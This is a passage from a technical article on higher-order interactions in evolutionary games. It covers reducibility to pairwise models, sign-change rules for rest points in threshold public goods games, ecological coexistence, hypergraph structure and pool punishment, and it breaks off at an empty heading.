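From here on, "higher-order interaction" means only a joint effect that no sum of pairwise effects reproduces. The type of network used to represent a game doesn't determine whether the game has such an interaction. A hypergraph, in which a single link can join several players, can represent the linear game, which has none. Moutuou (2026), in *Graphs as focal interaction systems in higher-order dynamics*, shows that a rule on an ordinary network can contain a product of two neighbours' states, which no sum of separate terms for each link can equal.

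Nonlinear dynamics don't prove that there is a higher-order interaction either, because the replicator equation is nonlinear even for two-player games. With two strategies, it contains the factor x(1−x), because a strategy spreads through those who already use it and only those who don't use it can adopt it. In a two-player game, the average gain from switching is linear in x, so the equation can have terms up to x³. An S-shaped rise in cooperation, or a tipping point between two stable states, can therefore come from pairwise payoffs alone.

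A different kind of nonlinearity appears in the average payoffs. *Mutualism and evolutionary multiplayer games* (2013) explains that these are quadratic in a three-player game because each individual interacts with two others. But group size only sets the highest power that can occur. In an additive game, all powers above the first cancel, so defectors in the linear five-player game earn 2.4x on average, although five players allow powers up to the fourth.

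### Reducible to what, and for what purpose?

So far the question has been whether a sum of two-player games gives exactly the right payoff in every group, which is a stricter standard than some purposes need. Pérez-Reche (2026), in *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems*, proposes a more general approach that starts by distinguishing mechanism, behaviour and representation. The mechanism is the rule by which the parts of a system affect one another. The behaviour is what the system does as a result, and the representation is the choice of variables and of how to encode the relations between them.

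Confusing the first two leads to bad inferences. Pérez-Reche discusses a multiplayer model in which cooperation appears abruptly and needs a critical mass of cooperators, and calls this behaviour "non-diagnostic" because many other nonlinear systems show it too. The number of rest points can be more informative. *Evolutionary games in the multiverse* (2010) notes that two-player games, with any number of strategies, have at most one isolated rest point at which all strategies are present. If a well-mixed population that follows the replicator equation has two such points, its members cannot be playing a two-player game.

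On Pérez-Reche's account, it makes no sense to call a model reducible without saying which simpler models are allowed, what they have to reproduce (the target), and how closely (the tolerance). In symbols, a model M* is reducible to a class of models if the class contains some M for which

d(Φ(M), Φ(M*)) ≤ ε

where Φ picks out the target, d measures the discrepancy and ε is the tolerance.

The key example shows how much the tolerance matters. If the target is the average payoff, even the best straight line is off by up to 0.24β over the whole range of x. But if key holders never make up more than 5% of the population, a straight line is accurate to within 0.002β, since groups with two of them are then rare. This approximation may be good enough for studying whether a few punishers can invade, but not for studying what happens once they are common.

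The choice of target can matter just as much. Chalub and Souza describe *zerinho-ou-um*, a children's game from Rio de Janeiro in which three players each show zero or one finger. If exactly two match, they win and the third is out. If all three match, they play again. With payoffs of 2 for winning, 1 for a replay and 0 for elimination, a player with zero, one or two matching co-players gets 0, 2 or 1. The increments, 2 and −1, are unequal, so the game is not additive.

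A game in which players get 0.5 for each co-player they match has payoffs of 0, 0.5 and 1, and is additive. The gains from switching are the same as in the previous game. When none, one or two co-players show zero fingers, the gain from showing zero instead of one is −1, 0 or 1, respectively. The two games therefore have the same replicator equation, and in both, a large well-mixed population ends up with everyone making the same move.

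What differs is a bonus of 1.5 that players of the children's game receive whenever their two co-players disagree with each other. This is a genuine joint effect, but a player gets it whichever move the player makes. *Priority Coordination Games* leaves out payoff terms of this kind as strategically irrelevant. They are not irrelevant to how well off people are, however. As the population moves from an even split to uniformity, the average payoff falls from 1.25 to 1 in the children's game and rises from 0.5 to 1 in the pairwise one. The replacement is perfect if the target is the share of each strategy, and badly wrong if the target is the average payoff. (In a structured population it might not even get the shares right, because players making different moves can have systematically different neighbours.)

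Whether a pairwise reduction exists also depends on which models are allowed. The key rule can keep a pairwise form if each co-player's effect can vary. If m co-players have keys, each adds β/m, so the total is always β. Arenas, Battiston and Gabrielli (2026), in *When higher-order interactions matter*, discuss a related theorem about social influence in groups. Under certain conditions, a pairwise model reproduces the group model exactly, but the weights on its links generally change with the state of the group. They stay constant when influence is linear. Arenas and colleagues conclude that a reduction can simply shift complexity from a model's structure to its rules. The β/m version does this because each co-player's contribution depends on how many others have keys.

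### Does a fund make punishment pairwise?

Pool punishment might also be reduced by adding the fund to the model as a variable, F, instead of letting the effects vary. Each punisher adds α to F, and each defector is fined β if F is above zero. Players never act on one another directly, and every step involves only one player and the fund. Does this remove the higher-order interaction?

Pérez-Reche works through a close parallel from ecology, in which several species affect one another only by eating the same resources. If the resources adjust quickly, an ecologist can eliminate them from the equations and describe each species' growth in terms of the other species alone. The new equations contain terms in which one species changes the effect of a second on a third. In the original equations, every interaction is between a species and a resource. Pérez-Reche concludes that the model is irreducible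 if only the species count as variables and reducible if the resources do as well.

By the same standard, pool punishment is pairwise once F is allowed, but the reason it was not additive remains. The fund adds up the fees, and then the first fee raises the fine from 0 to β while later fees leave it unchanged. The increments are again β, 0, 0, 0, now in a rule with a single input. Rommens and colleagues show that something similar is always possible. Any function of several variables with finitely many states can be written as a function of one variable that encodes them all, and the joint dependence is then hidden inside the function.

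What the new variable records also matters. Suppose everyone pays at the same moment and the variable records only whether the fund is empty. The link from the fund to the fine is then trivial, but whether the fund is empty depends jointly on all the players, so the higher-order interaction is now in the link from the players to the fund. Pérez-Reche finds a similar limitation in a model of interacting magnetic spins, where an auxiliary variable makes the description pairwise only if a variable with many possible states counts as a single variable.

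Still, the fund deserves to be taken more seriously than an arbitrary code because it can be a real account with a balance that people can check. If an outsider pays the fee, defectors face a fine even though their group has no punisher. If the treasurer steals the money, defectors escape the fine even though their group has several punishers. A model that includes F can represent both cases, unlike a payoff table based on strategies alone. Pérez-Reche likewise gives weight to whether an added variable corresponds to something measurable, as the resources do and the auxiliary spin variable does not.

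Including the fund gives a better explanation of how a fine comes about. But as long as the fund starts each round empty, it doesn't change which strategies spread, because the group composition determines F and the 45 payoffs are the same as before. In this sense, the fund moves the higher-order interaction without removing it, and the result of Rommens and colleagues applies to the payoffs with or without the fund.

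If money carried over from one round to the next, a defector might be fined because of fees that players paid several rounds ago, and the current group composition would no longer determine the payoff. Pérez-Reche notes that eliminating a variable generally makes the remaining equations depend on the past, unless that variable adjusts quickly. If the fund changed slowly, even the full table of 45 payoffs would not be enough to determine what each player receives.

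## How does nonlinearity change which strategies can coexist?

In the linear game, cooperators and defectors cannot coexist in a well-mixed population, because the gain from switching has the same sign in every group. With nonlinear payoffs, the sign can vary between groups. If contributing yields a higher payoff than defecting when cooperators are rare but not when they are common, the two strategies can coexist stably. If it yields a higher payoff only when cooperators are common, which strategy takes over depends on their starting shares.

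### The sign-change rule

Let d_j be the gain from switching to C when j co-players contribute. A mixture is at rest when the average gain is zero:

g(x) = Σ_j P(j) d_j = 0

Here P(j) is the binomial chance of meeting j contributors. Solving this equation can be hard, but Peña and colleagues show that the signs of the gains give most of the answer. The number of mixed rest points equals the number of sign changes in the sequence from d_0 to d_k, ignoring zeros, or is smaller by an even number. The first and last signs determine whether all-D and all-C are stable, and stable and unstable rest points alternate between these two states.

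| Signs of the gains | Mixed rest points | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|---|
| − | None | All-D |
| + | None | All-C |
| + − | One, stable | A stable mixture |
| − + | One, unstable | All-D or all-C, depending on the start |
| − + − | Two or none | All-D; with two rest points, also a stable mixture |
| + − + | Two or none | All-C; with two rest points, also a stable mixture |

(In a borderline case the average gain touches zero without crossing it. Such a rest point counts twice.)

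To see why the rule holds, divide g(x) by (1−x)^k, which is positive and so leaves the sign alone. With y = x/(1−x), the number of cooperators per defector, the result for k=4 is

d_0 + 4d_1 y + 6d_2 y² + 4d_3 y³ + d_4 y⁴

This is a polynomial in y whose coefficients have the same signs as the gains, because 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1 are all positive. By Descartes' rule of signs, it has at most as many positive roots as its coefficients have sign changes, and any shortfall is even. Each positive y corresponds to exactly one x between 0 and 1, so the same rule applies to the number of mixed rest points.

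Suppose the gains change sign only once, from positive to negative. As y grows, every negative term grows faster than every positive one, so once the negative terms outweigh the positive ones, they continue to do so. The shortfall is even because the first and last gains fix the sign of g(x) near x=0 and near x=1, and g(x) crosses zero an even number of times if those signs agree and an odd number if they differ.

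A polynomial in this weighted form is called a Bernstein polynomial, and it keeps much of the shape of the sequence of gains. If the gains rise from left to right, so does g(x), and if they rise and then fall, g(x) has a single peak.

### From one volunteer to unanimity

Take a threshold game with k=4, a benefit of 5 and a cost of 1. When one volunteer is enough, the gains are 4, −1, −1, −1 and −1, with one sign change from plus to minus. There must be exactly one mixed rest point, and it must be stable. Volunteering makes a difference only if none of the four co-players volunteers, so

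g(x) = 5(1−x)⁴ − 1

This is zero when (1−x)⁴ = 0.2, which gives about 33% volunteers.

When the group needs three contributors, the gains are −1, −1, 4, −1 and −1. A contribution now matters only if exactly two co-players contribute:

g(x) = 5 × 6x²(1−x)² − 1

This is zero at about 24% and 76%. Below 24% cooperators die out. Above it they approach 76% from either side. The other thresholds follow in the same way:

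| Contributors needed | Gains from switching, D to C | Unstable point | Stable state with cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, −1, −1, −1, −1 | None | 33% |
| 2 | −1, 4, −1, −1, −1 | 6% | 55% |
| 3 | −1, −1, 4, −1, −1 | 24% | 76% |
| 4 | −1, −1, −1, 4, −1 | 45% | 94% |
| 5 | −1, −1, −1, −1, 4 | 67% | 100% |

A higher threshold makes cooperation harder to start but leaves more cooperators once it is established. A linear good does not produce a stable mixture of cooperators and defectors at any value. If the good is worth 5 to each member when everyone contributes, each contribution adds 1 to every member's benefit, which equals the cost of contributing. Contributing then brings no net gain, so selection favors neither strategy. If the good is worth less than 5, defectors take over, and if it is worth more, cooperators do.

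Strategies can coexist stably in a mixture that earns the group less than another mixture would. When one volunteer is needed, 13% of groups in the stable mixture have no volunteer and get nothing. Everyone earns 4 on average, the same as if everybody volunteered, but the average would be about 4.4 if 55% of the population volunteered. In groups of ten, the share of volunteers falls to 16% and the share of groups with none rises to 17%.

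### When a sign change disappears

The gains can change sign without producing a rest point, because g(x) averages over several columns of the table. The S-shaped benefit from earlier, with b=3, has gains of −0.9, −0.3, 0.4, −0.3 and −0.9. These change sign twice, but the average gain stays below −0.1 in every mixture, so defectors always take over. The corresponding sharp threshold, also with b=3, has a stable mixture at 62% cooperators. For the pattern − + −, one therefore also has to calculate the peak of g(x) to tell whether a stable mixture exists.

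Peña and colleagues prove that every threshold strictly between one and the full group has a critical cost at which the two mixed rest points merge and disappear. In the example with three contributors needed, the chance that exactly two co-players contribute is at most 6/16, so the critical cost is 5 × 6/16 = 1.875. As the cost rises from 1 to that level, the stable share of cooperators falls from 76% to 50%, and any further rise drops it to zero. Lowering the cost again does not bring cooperators back, because all-D is stable. When one volunteer is enough, by contrast, the share falls smoothly and reaches zero only when the cost equals the benefit.

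Refunds affect which strategies can spread more than their effect on payoffs would suggest. If contributors pay only when the group reaches three, the gains become 0, 0, 4, −1 and −1. This removes the leading minus signs and leaves one sign change. The stable mixture hardly moves, from 76% to 77% cooperators, but the barrier at 24% disappears, so cooperators can spread from any starting share. They spread very slowly at first because a rare cooperator seldom meets two others.

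A threshold can also arise from repeating a linear game. Peña and colleagues analyse a model in which reciprocators contribute in the first round and keep contributing as long as at least M group members contributed in the previous round. In the running example (k=4, r=3, c=1) with M=3 and five further rounds, the gains from switching to reciprocity are −0.4, −0.4, 3.6, −2.4 and −2.4 for 0 to 4 reciprocators among the co-players. A population that starts with more than 16% reciprocators settles at 61%. With fewer than about two further rounds, only defectors persist.

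### The four regimes of synergy and discounting

In the game where each contribution is worth w times the one before, the gain from switching is

d_j = [rc/(k+1)] × w^j − c

These gains rise steadily if w is above 1 and fall steadily if it is below 1, so they change sign at most once. The signs of the first and last gains therefore determine whether the strategies can coexist. The first gain is positive if r exceeds k+1, and the last is positive if r × w^k exceeds k+1.

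| | r × w^k below k+1 | r × w^k above k+1 |
|---|---|---|
| r below k+1 | All-D | All-D or all-C, depending on the start |
| r above k+1 | A stable mixture | All-C |

The mixed rest point, where there is one, has an exact formula, because the average gain simplifies to [rc/(k+1)] × (1−x+wx)^k − c. Setting this to zero gives

x* = {[(k+1)/r]^(1/k) − 1}/(w−1)

In the synergy example from earlier (w=2, r=0.5), x* is 78% and unstable, so cooperators spread only if they start above that share. In the discounting example (w=0.5, r=8), x* is 22% and stable. Diminishing returns therefore help cooperators and defectors coexist, while increasing returns prevent it.

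Peña and colleagues point out that these four regimes also occur in two-player games. For example, playing a separate snowdrift game with each co-player produces a stable mixture, even though the total payoff is additive. A stable mixture of two strategies is therefore not evidence of a higher-order interaction. However, no two-player game in a well-mixed population can produce the two mixed rest points seen in the threshold games.

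The method also shows that a more complicated version of the game, in which successive contributions change in value at one rate for cooperators and another for defectors, has at most two mixed rest points in a group of any size. The gains in this version change direction at most once along the row, so they change sign at most twice. Hauert, Michor and colleagues had stated that it could have up to k mixed rest points.

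### More strategies

A mixture of three strategies is at rest when all three earn the same payoff, which gives two equations, for example π_C = π_D and π_D = π_O. Each equation traces a curve through the triangle of possible population shares. In a two-player game the curves are straight lines, which cross at most once unless they coincide. With more players the curves can bend and cross more than once. *Evolutionary games in the multiverse* shows a four-player game in which two cubic curves cross nine times. It also proves that a game with d players and n strategies has at most (d−1)^(n−1) isolated rest points at which every strategy is present, or k^(n−1) in the notation used here. For five players and three strategies, the size of the pool punishment game, the limit is 16.

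One way to find out how often games come near it is to draw all the payoffs at random. In *On the expected number of equilibria in a multi-player multi-strategy evolutionary game*, Duong and Han (2014) calculated the average number of such rest points for normally distributed payoffs.

| Number of players | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two strategies: maximum | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
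| Two strategies: average | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.98 | 1.16 | 1.84 |
| Three strategies: maximum | 1 | 4 | 9 | 16 | 81 |
| Three strategies: average | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.92 | 1.29 | 3.27 |

(The averages for three strategies with more than two players are less secure, because the calculation treats payoff differences as independent when they share a term.)

For two strategies, Duong and Han prove that the chance of having the maximum number of mixed rest points tends to zero as the group grows. By the sign-change rule, a game can have k mixed rest points only if all k+1 gains alternate in sign. If each sign is a coin toss, this happens in 1 of 2^k games, which is 1 in 16 for five players and 1 in 512 for ten. Averaging removes some of these cases. In three-player games, for example, the signs alternate a quarter of the time, but Gokhale and Traulsen (2014), in *Evolutionary multiplayer games*, give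 the chance of two mixed rest points as 61/450, or about 14%. With three strategies, however, more than one rest point is not rare. *Evolutionary games in the multiverse* found two or more in about 24% of random four-player games.

These figures describe what is typical when nothing is known about the payoffs, but usually something is known. Real benefits usually rise with the number of contributors, and most games in the literature have gains that change sign at most twice. Rest points can also be unstable. In random games with two strategies, half of them are, so a random five-player game of this kind has 0.58 stable mixtures on average. With three or more strategies, all of them can persist in a cycle without any stable rest point.

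### Do higher-order interactions favour coexistence in general?

Ecologists have debated the same question about species. In 1972 Robert May showed that a community with random interactions between pairs of species becomes less stable as the number of species grows, which leaves very diverse communities unexplained. Higher-order interactions are one proposed explanation.

*Higher-order interactions stabilize dynamics in competitive network models* (Grilli, Barabás and colleagues, 2017) studies models that generalise rock-paper-scissors. With three species, if two randomly drawn individuals compete for each vacant site and the winner's species takes it, the population cycles indefinitely because the product of the three species' shares stays constant. If three individuals are drawn instead, and the winner of the first contest faces the third, the product rises until all three shares are equal,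 so the population spirals into a stable mixture. Every contest is still between two individuals, but a species' chance of gaining a site now depends jointly on two rivals.

In *High-order species interactions shape ecosystem diversity*, Bairey, Kelsic and Kishony (2016) simulated communities with random interactions in which each species limits its own growth. They strengthened the interactions until 5% of the communities lost a species. With pairwise interactions, larger communities tolerated only weaker interactions, as May had found. With three-way interactions, the number of species made no difference, and with four-way interactions, larger communities tolerated stronger interactions. When both pairwise and four-way interactions were present, there were some interaction strengths at which a community of 8 species could survive but communities of 5 or 18 could not.

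Gibbs, Levin and Levine (2022), in *Coexistence in diverse communities with higher-order interactions*, also drew interactions at random but reached the opposite conclusion. They found that communities with more species tolerate less variation in three-way interactions, and that this tolerance falls even faster than it does for pairwise ones. They attribute the disagreement with Bairey and colleagues to how the two models measure abundance. In the earlier model, abundances always add up to one, while in the later one each species' abundance depends on its own growth rate and self-limitation, so the total can grow with the number of species.

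A rough calculation reproduces both results. In a community of N species, each species is affected by about N pairwise interactions or N² three-way interactions, whose coefficients have standard deviation σ. Because the signs of these effects are random, they largely cancel, and their sum grows only as the square root of their number.

If the total is fixed, each abundance is about 1/N. A pairwise effect then has size σ/N and a three-way effect σ/N², so the sums are about σ/√N and σ/N. For the community to survive, these must stay below the self-limitation, which is also about 1/N. If the total is free, each abundance is about 1, the sums are σ√N and σN, and the self-limitation is about 1. The largest tolerable σ is therefore roughly:

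| Interactions | Total abundance fixed | Total abundance free |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | 1/√N | 1/√N |
| Three-way | 1 | 1/N |
| Four-way | √N | 1/(N√N) |

The choice makes no difference to pairwise interactions, which may be why it attracted little attention before. Bairey and colleagues had warned that their scaling depends on a constant total. Which column applies depends on the ecosystem. A fixed total makes sense where species compete for a fixed amount of space, but less sense where each new species brings its own food supply.

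This explanation does not explain away the result of Grilli and colleagues. Pérez-Reche notes that their model also fixes the total, but in the rock-paper-scissors example only the number of contestants changes, while the number of species stays at three and the total stays at one.

Which species can coexist also depends on the form of the interaction. In the model of Gibbs and colleagues, making three-way interactions more harmful on average sometimes let more species coexist. This happened because interactions that vary and are only weakly harmful on average include some beneficial ones, and species that benefit each other can grow explosively and crowd out the rest. When Gibbs and colleagues made the interactions level off at high abundance, more harm led to fewer species coexisting. *Tipping points are typical in ecosystems with higher-order interactions* reports that higher-order interactions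 typically make coexistence end abruptly, as it does in the threshold game when the cost passes 1.875.

Stable microbial communities contain many species that cannot coexist in pairs. Aguadé-Gorgorió and Kéfi (2026), in *Emergent coexistence and the limits of reductionism in ecological communities*, reproduced this pattern with pairwise interactions alone, through chains of indirect effects. Coexistence among many species therefore does not imply a higher-order interaction.

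The fixed-total column applies to evolutionary games, because the replicator equation tracks shares, which add up to one. But the stability that Bairey and colleagues found also relies on self-limitation, which they built into every species. In a game, self-limitation has to come from the payoffs. It does in the volunteer's dilemma, where the payoff from volunteering falls as volunteers become more common. In a game with increasing returns, a strategy's payoff rises as it becomes more common, and the higher-order interaction drives one of the strategies out.

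## Does it matter that groups overlap in a network?

So far, we have assumed that groups form at random. In a structured population, players meet only their neighbours, and their groups overlap. This changes both whom players affect and whom they copy. A network changes who meets whom even when payoffs are additive, so this effect has to be separated from the effect of nonlinear payoffs, although researchers often attribute results from structured populations to higher-order interactions.

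### Two ways to place groups on a network

An ordinary network shows which pairs of players are linked but not which groups they form. The usual solution is the neighbour-hosted game, in which every player hosts a game with all its neighbours. As *Cooperation with both synergistic and local interactions can be worse than each* (2014) explains, a player with k neighbours takes part in k+1 games of k+1 players each.

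On a square grid where everyone has four neighbours, a player meets four co-players in each of five games, for a total of 20 encounters. Only 8 of these are with the player's neighbours, and the other 12 are with eight players two steps away. Wei, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation in Public Goods Games over Uniform Random Hypergraphs with Game Transitions*, consider it unrealistic for unlinked players to affect each other's payoffs.

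*Topology independent impact of noise on cooperation in spatial public goods games* (2009) points out that the extra encounters also create triangles of players who all meet one another, which a square grid otherwise lacks. These triangles influence how errors in imitation affect cooperation. Pairwise and group games behave differently, and *Evolutionary dynamics of group interactions on structured populations* (2013) concludes from this that group interactions are more than a sum of pairwise ones. This doesn't follow for linear payoffs, because the pairwise games in the comparison include only a player's four neighbours, not the players two steps away.

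The alternative is a hypergraph, which lists each group explicitly as a hyperedge. Alvarez-Rodriguez, Battiston and colleagues (2020), in *Evolutionary dynamics of higher-order interactions in social networks*, argue for this approach because an ordinary network offers no unique way to define groups. Suppose Ann, Bo and Cy all know one another, and Cy also knows Di. These four links are compatible with several sets of groups:

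| Rule | Groups |
|---|---|
| Hypergraph with one group of three | Ann, Bo and Cy; Cy and Di |
| Hypergraph of pairs | Ann and Bo; Ann and Cy; Bo and Cy; Cy and Di |
| Neighbour-hosted games | Ann, Bo and Cy (twice); all four; Cy and Di |

Under the last rule, Ann and Di play together although they don't know each other, and Ann and Bo share three games instead of one.

### Same encounters, different groups

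These sets of groups differ in who meets whom and how often, so comparing them would not isolate the effect of a nonlinear payoff. A slightly larger example does. Number six players from 1 to 6 and link every two of them unless their numbers add up to 7, like opposite faces of a die. The 12 links can form four groups of three in two ways:

| | Arrangement A | Arrangement B |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | 123, 145, 246, 356 | 124, 135, 236, 456 |
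| Contributors in each group if 1, 2 and 3 contribute | 3, 1, 1, 1 | 2, 2, 2, 0 |
| Groups that reach a threshold of two | 1 | 3 |

In both arrangements, every player belongs to two groups and meets each of its four neighbours exactly once, so in an additive game every player earns the same in A as in B, whoever contributes. But if a group needs two contributors to succeed, one group succeeds in A and three succeed in B. No two-player game on the 12 links can reproduce both outcomes, because the links and the strategies are identical in A and B.

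### When does a game on a hypergraph reduce to pairs?

In *Hyperedge approximation for stochastic processes on higher-order networks*, Sheng, McAvoy and colleagues (2026) analyse large populations in which each player belongs to G groups of k+1 players. Occasionally, a random player copies a co-player, with a slight preference for those who earn more. Selection favours cooperation if a lone cooperator takes over more often than it would by chance.

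The analysis starts with an additive game, in which a cooperator pays c in each group and gives b to each of its k co-players there. Selection favours cooperation when b/c > G, where G is the number of groups each player belongs to, whatever the group size. This happens because players copy their neighbours, so cooperators tend to end up near other cooperators. Across its other groups, a cooperator has on average one more cooperating co-player than a defector. That co-player gives it an extra b, which must exceed the Gc it pays to cooperate in all G groups.

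The same rule, b/c > G, follows from two-player games. If each cost is spread over the k co-players in the group, a player plays Gk two-player games in which cooperating costs c/k. The known rule for pairwise games is that the benefit-to-cost ratio must exceed the number of neighbours. Here that means b/(c/k) > Gk, which simplifies to b/c > G. Sheng and colleagues therefore treat the additive result as a check on their method.

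This reduction does not apply to the game with synergy or discounting, where each contribution is worth w times the one before. Unless w=1, a defector with at least two co-players gains a different amount from each additional cooperator among them. The next table uses the formulas of Sheng and colleagues to show, for groups of three, how large r, the multiplication factor of the first contribution, must be for selection to favour cooperation.

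| | w=0.5 | w=1 | w=2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very many groups per player (the well-mixed limit) | 4.24 | 3.00 | 1.64 |
| Two groups per player | 3.22 | 2.00 | 0.93 |
| Reduction due to structure | 24% | 33% | 43% |

Structure helps cooperation in all three games, including the additive one, so this benefit is not evidence of a higher-order interaction. But the effects of structure and nonlinear payoffs don't simply add up, because structure brings cooperators together in the same groups, and this helps more when later contributions are more productive than earlier ones.

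The method is an approximation, although it agreed closely with simulations. Exact results are possible for small groups, and Sheng, Su, Wang and Plotkin calculated them in 2024 for nonlinear public goods games on arbitrary hypergraphs. According to *Emergence of cooperation in nonlinear higher-order public goods games* (Llabrés, Sadekar and colleagues, 2026), cooperation fared better on these hypergraphs than on pairwise networks or in well-mixed populations. However, the exact method takes a lot of computation, involving a system of roughly 100 million equations for groups of three in a population of 100.

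### How much depends on whom players copy?

Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues simulated the linear game with 1,000 players in random groups of two to five. Each player compared its payoff with that of the highest earner in one of its groups. When players belonged to many groups, cooperation needed r to exceed about k+1, as in a well-mixed population. When there were barely enough groups to connect everyone, cooperators survived at lower values of r because some parts of the population were nearly isolated, which protected cooperators there from defectors.

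Adding hubs, players who belong to very many groups, removed some of this shelter and moved the threshold back towards k+1. The paper calls its subject higher-order interactions, but the payoffs within each group are linear, so the games have no higher-order interaction in the sense used here. The results show the effect of who meets and copies whom.

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A unified framework for imitation dynamics on higher-order networks*, keep the groups fixed and vary the copying rule. A player picks some of its groups, consults the same number of co-players in each, and copies one of them, with a preference for higher earners. Their formula gives the following thresholds for the linear game when everyone belongs to two groups of three:

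| Co-players consulted | Chance that two of them come from different groups | r must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Both from one group | 0 | 3.0 |
| All four | 2/3 | 2.0 |
| One from each group | 1 | 1.8 |

If players consult only one group at a time, the advantage of structure disappears. A defector earns more than a cooperator in the same group, so defection looks attractive. Players who consult several groups can also see that groups with more cooperators do better. Lin and colleagues call the quantity in the middle column information diversity. They prove that higher values make cooperation easier in every multiplayer social dilemma, linear or not, if selection is weak and all players have the same number of equally large groups.

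### Abrupt transitions to cooperation

Civilini, Sadekar and colleagues (2023), in *Explosive cooperation in social dilemmas on higher-order networks*, mix two-player and three-player games. In their main example, the gains from switching to cooperation are:

| Cooperating co-players | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-player game | −0.5 | −0.5 | |
| Three-player game | −0.5 | 2.5 | −0.5 |

If a fraction p of the games have three players and a fraction x of a well-mixed population cooperates, the average gain is

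−0.5 + 6p × x(1−x)

The product x(1−x) is largest at x=1/2, where the average gain is 1.5p − 0.5. This gain is negative when p is below one third, so defectors always take over. Just above that value, a stable state with about 50% cooperators appears. When half the games have three players, the stable share of cooperators is 79%, but the population reaches it only if it starts with more than 21% cooperators.

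Simulations on random hypergraphs with 1,000 players and about 20 games per player closely matched these well-mixed predictions. The jump therefore comes from the sign pattern − + −, as in the threshold games above, and the network contributes little to it.

Group size alone doesn't produce it either. In an additive three-player game, the middle gain would be halfway between the outer two, at −0.5. The fraction p would then drop out of the equation, and defectors would take over no matter how many three-player games there were.

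Llabrés and colleagues study games of two sizes, each with its own degree of synergy or discounting. If both sizes have synergy or both have discounting, the outcomes are the same as with a single size. If one has synergy and the other discounting, a well-mixed population can have two stable states, one with a mixture of cooperators and defectors and one with full cooperation.

Suppose three quarters of the games are between pairs, where a second contribution adds nothing. The rest are between three players, and each further contribution is worth 2.5 times the one before. With r=2.25 and c=1, the population settles at 14% cooperators if it starts with less than 53% cooperators, and at full cooperation if it starts with more.

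This outcome does not occur in games of a single size with only synergy or only discounting, but it does not require mixed sizes. Averaging over the two kinds of game gives the same equation as a single three-player game with gains of about 0.03, −0.11 and 0.17, whose signs follow the pattern + − +.

On networks with hubs, Llabrés and colleagues found more cooperation, whereas Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues had found less. Their models differ in several ways, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement comes from nonlinearity. Llabrés and colleagues use nonlinear payoffs and add them up over all of a player's games, which can give hubs very high totals. Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues use linear payoffs and average them over a player's games.

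Whether a structural feature matters can also depend on the form of the game. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Group Cooperation on Heterogeneous Higher-Order Networks* (2025) reports that mixing group sizes makes cooperation easier in multiplayer snowdrift games but has almost no effect in public goods games.

### Can pairwise interactions produce the same jump?

Civilini and colleagues describe higher-order interactions as a novel explanation for the survival of cooperation, but Pérez-Reche objects that many other nonlinear systems show the same behaviour. He raises a related objection to Guo and colleagues, who found coexistence on a higher-order network and stated that pairwise games could not reproduce it on any network. They compared their model with only one pairwise model, and spatial structure can produce coexistence in pairwise games too.

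Villegas and Meloni (2026), in *Directed percolation in higher-order social dilemmas*, turn the objection into a working model. They take the game of Civilini and colleagues with all gains divided by five, which leaves the rest points unchanged, and replace it with a process in which every event involves at most two entities:

- When two cooperators meet, they can leave a short-lived memory. A defector who encounters it may become a cooperator.
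- When a cooperator and a defector meet, they can leave a different memory, which may turn a cooperator into a defector.
- When a defector encounters the cooperators' memory, this can create a third kind, which also turns cooperators into defectors.

Two cooperators meet at a rate proportional to x², so the amount of memory they leave is also proportional to x². A defector who encounters this memory is therefore affected as if by two cooperators at once. With suitable rates, the process has exactly the same rest points as the group game. In simulations with up to 50,000 players, the critical mass was also the same.

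Villegas and Meloni tested the abrupt transition only in well-mixed populations and on random hypergraphs, where the well-mixed equations work well. On a two-dimensional lattice, they compared two-player and three-player games with payoffs for which cooperation disappears gradually. Both games followed the same statistical laws near the point of disappearance, but cooperation disappeared at quite different payoffs in each. Predicting whether cooperation will survive in a particular population therefore still requires knowing which game people are playing.

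Two-player games alone cannot produce the jump in a well-mixed population, because they have at most one isolated mixed rest point. The memory model avoids this limit by adding variables, much as a fund does in pool punishment. An observer who sees only the jump cannot tell the two explanations apart. Villegas and Meloni suggest experiments to distinguish the effect of meeting two cooperators at once from the effect of remembering two met one after the other.

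### What should a fair comparison hold fixed?

Even the question of whether groups of three are better for cooperation than pairs has no single answer. For the linear game, Sheng and colleagues find that r must exceed (k+1)G/(G+1) in groups of two or three. This gives:

| | Pairs, four per player | Threes, four per player | Threes, two per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Critical r | 1.6 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
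| Critical r divided by group size | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.67 |

Pairs are better for cooperation than groups of three when compared by r, but not when compared by r divided by group size, which is the fraction of a contribution that returns to the contributor. By the second measure, groups of three are equally good if the number of groups stays the same and better if the number of neighbours does. Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues use this measure when they report that larger groups favour cooperation in sparse hypergraphs. Pérez-Reche describes a similar problem in models of synchronisation, where the modeller's choice of how to scale the strength of group interactions can produce an apparent effect on stability.

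To isolate a higher-order interaction, a comparison should have the same players meet equally often in groups of the same size, with the same copying rule, strength of selection and overall scale of payoffs. Arrangements A and B meet these conditions. One can also keep the groups of a hypergraph and replace the nonlinear payoffs with additive ones of similar size. If the outcome changes, the joint effects of co-players are responsible.

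Testing whether overlap matters requires doing the opposite, holding the game fixed and changing only the groups. Sadekar, Civilini and colleagues (2025) report in *Drivers of cooperation in social dilemmas on higher-order networks* that cooperation can benefit when pairwise games take place within larger groups. Unlike players in traditional models, theirs can also behave differently in pairs and in groups. Comparing their model with a traditional one would therefore mix the effect of overlap with that of the additional strategies. Varying only how many pairs lie within groups would isolate the effect of overlap.

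## What is pool punishment, and when is one punisher enough?

Players can affect one another's payoffs through punishment as well as through the public good. In models of pool punishment, punishers always pay in advance, but how the fine depends on the number of punishers varies between models. One option is the rule that one punisher is enough, which served earlier as an example of a higher-order interaction.

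### Paying before or after

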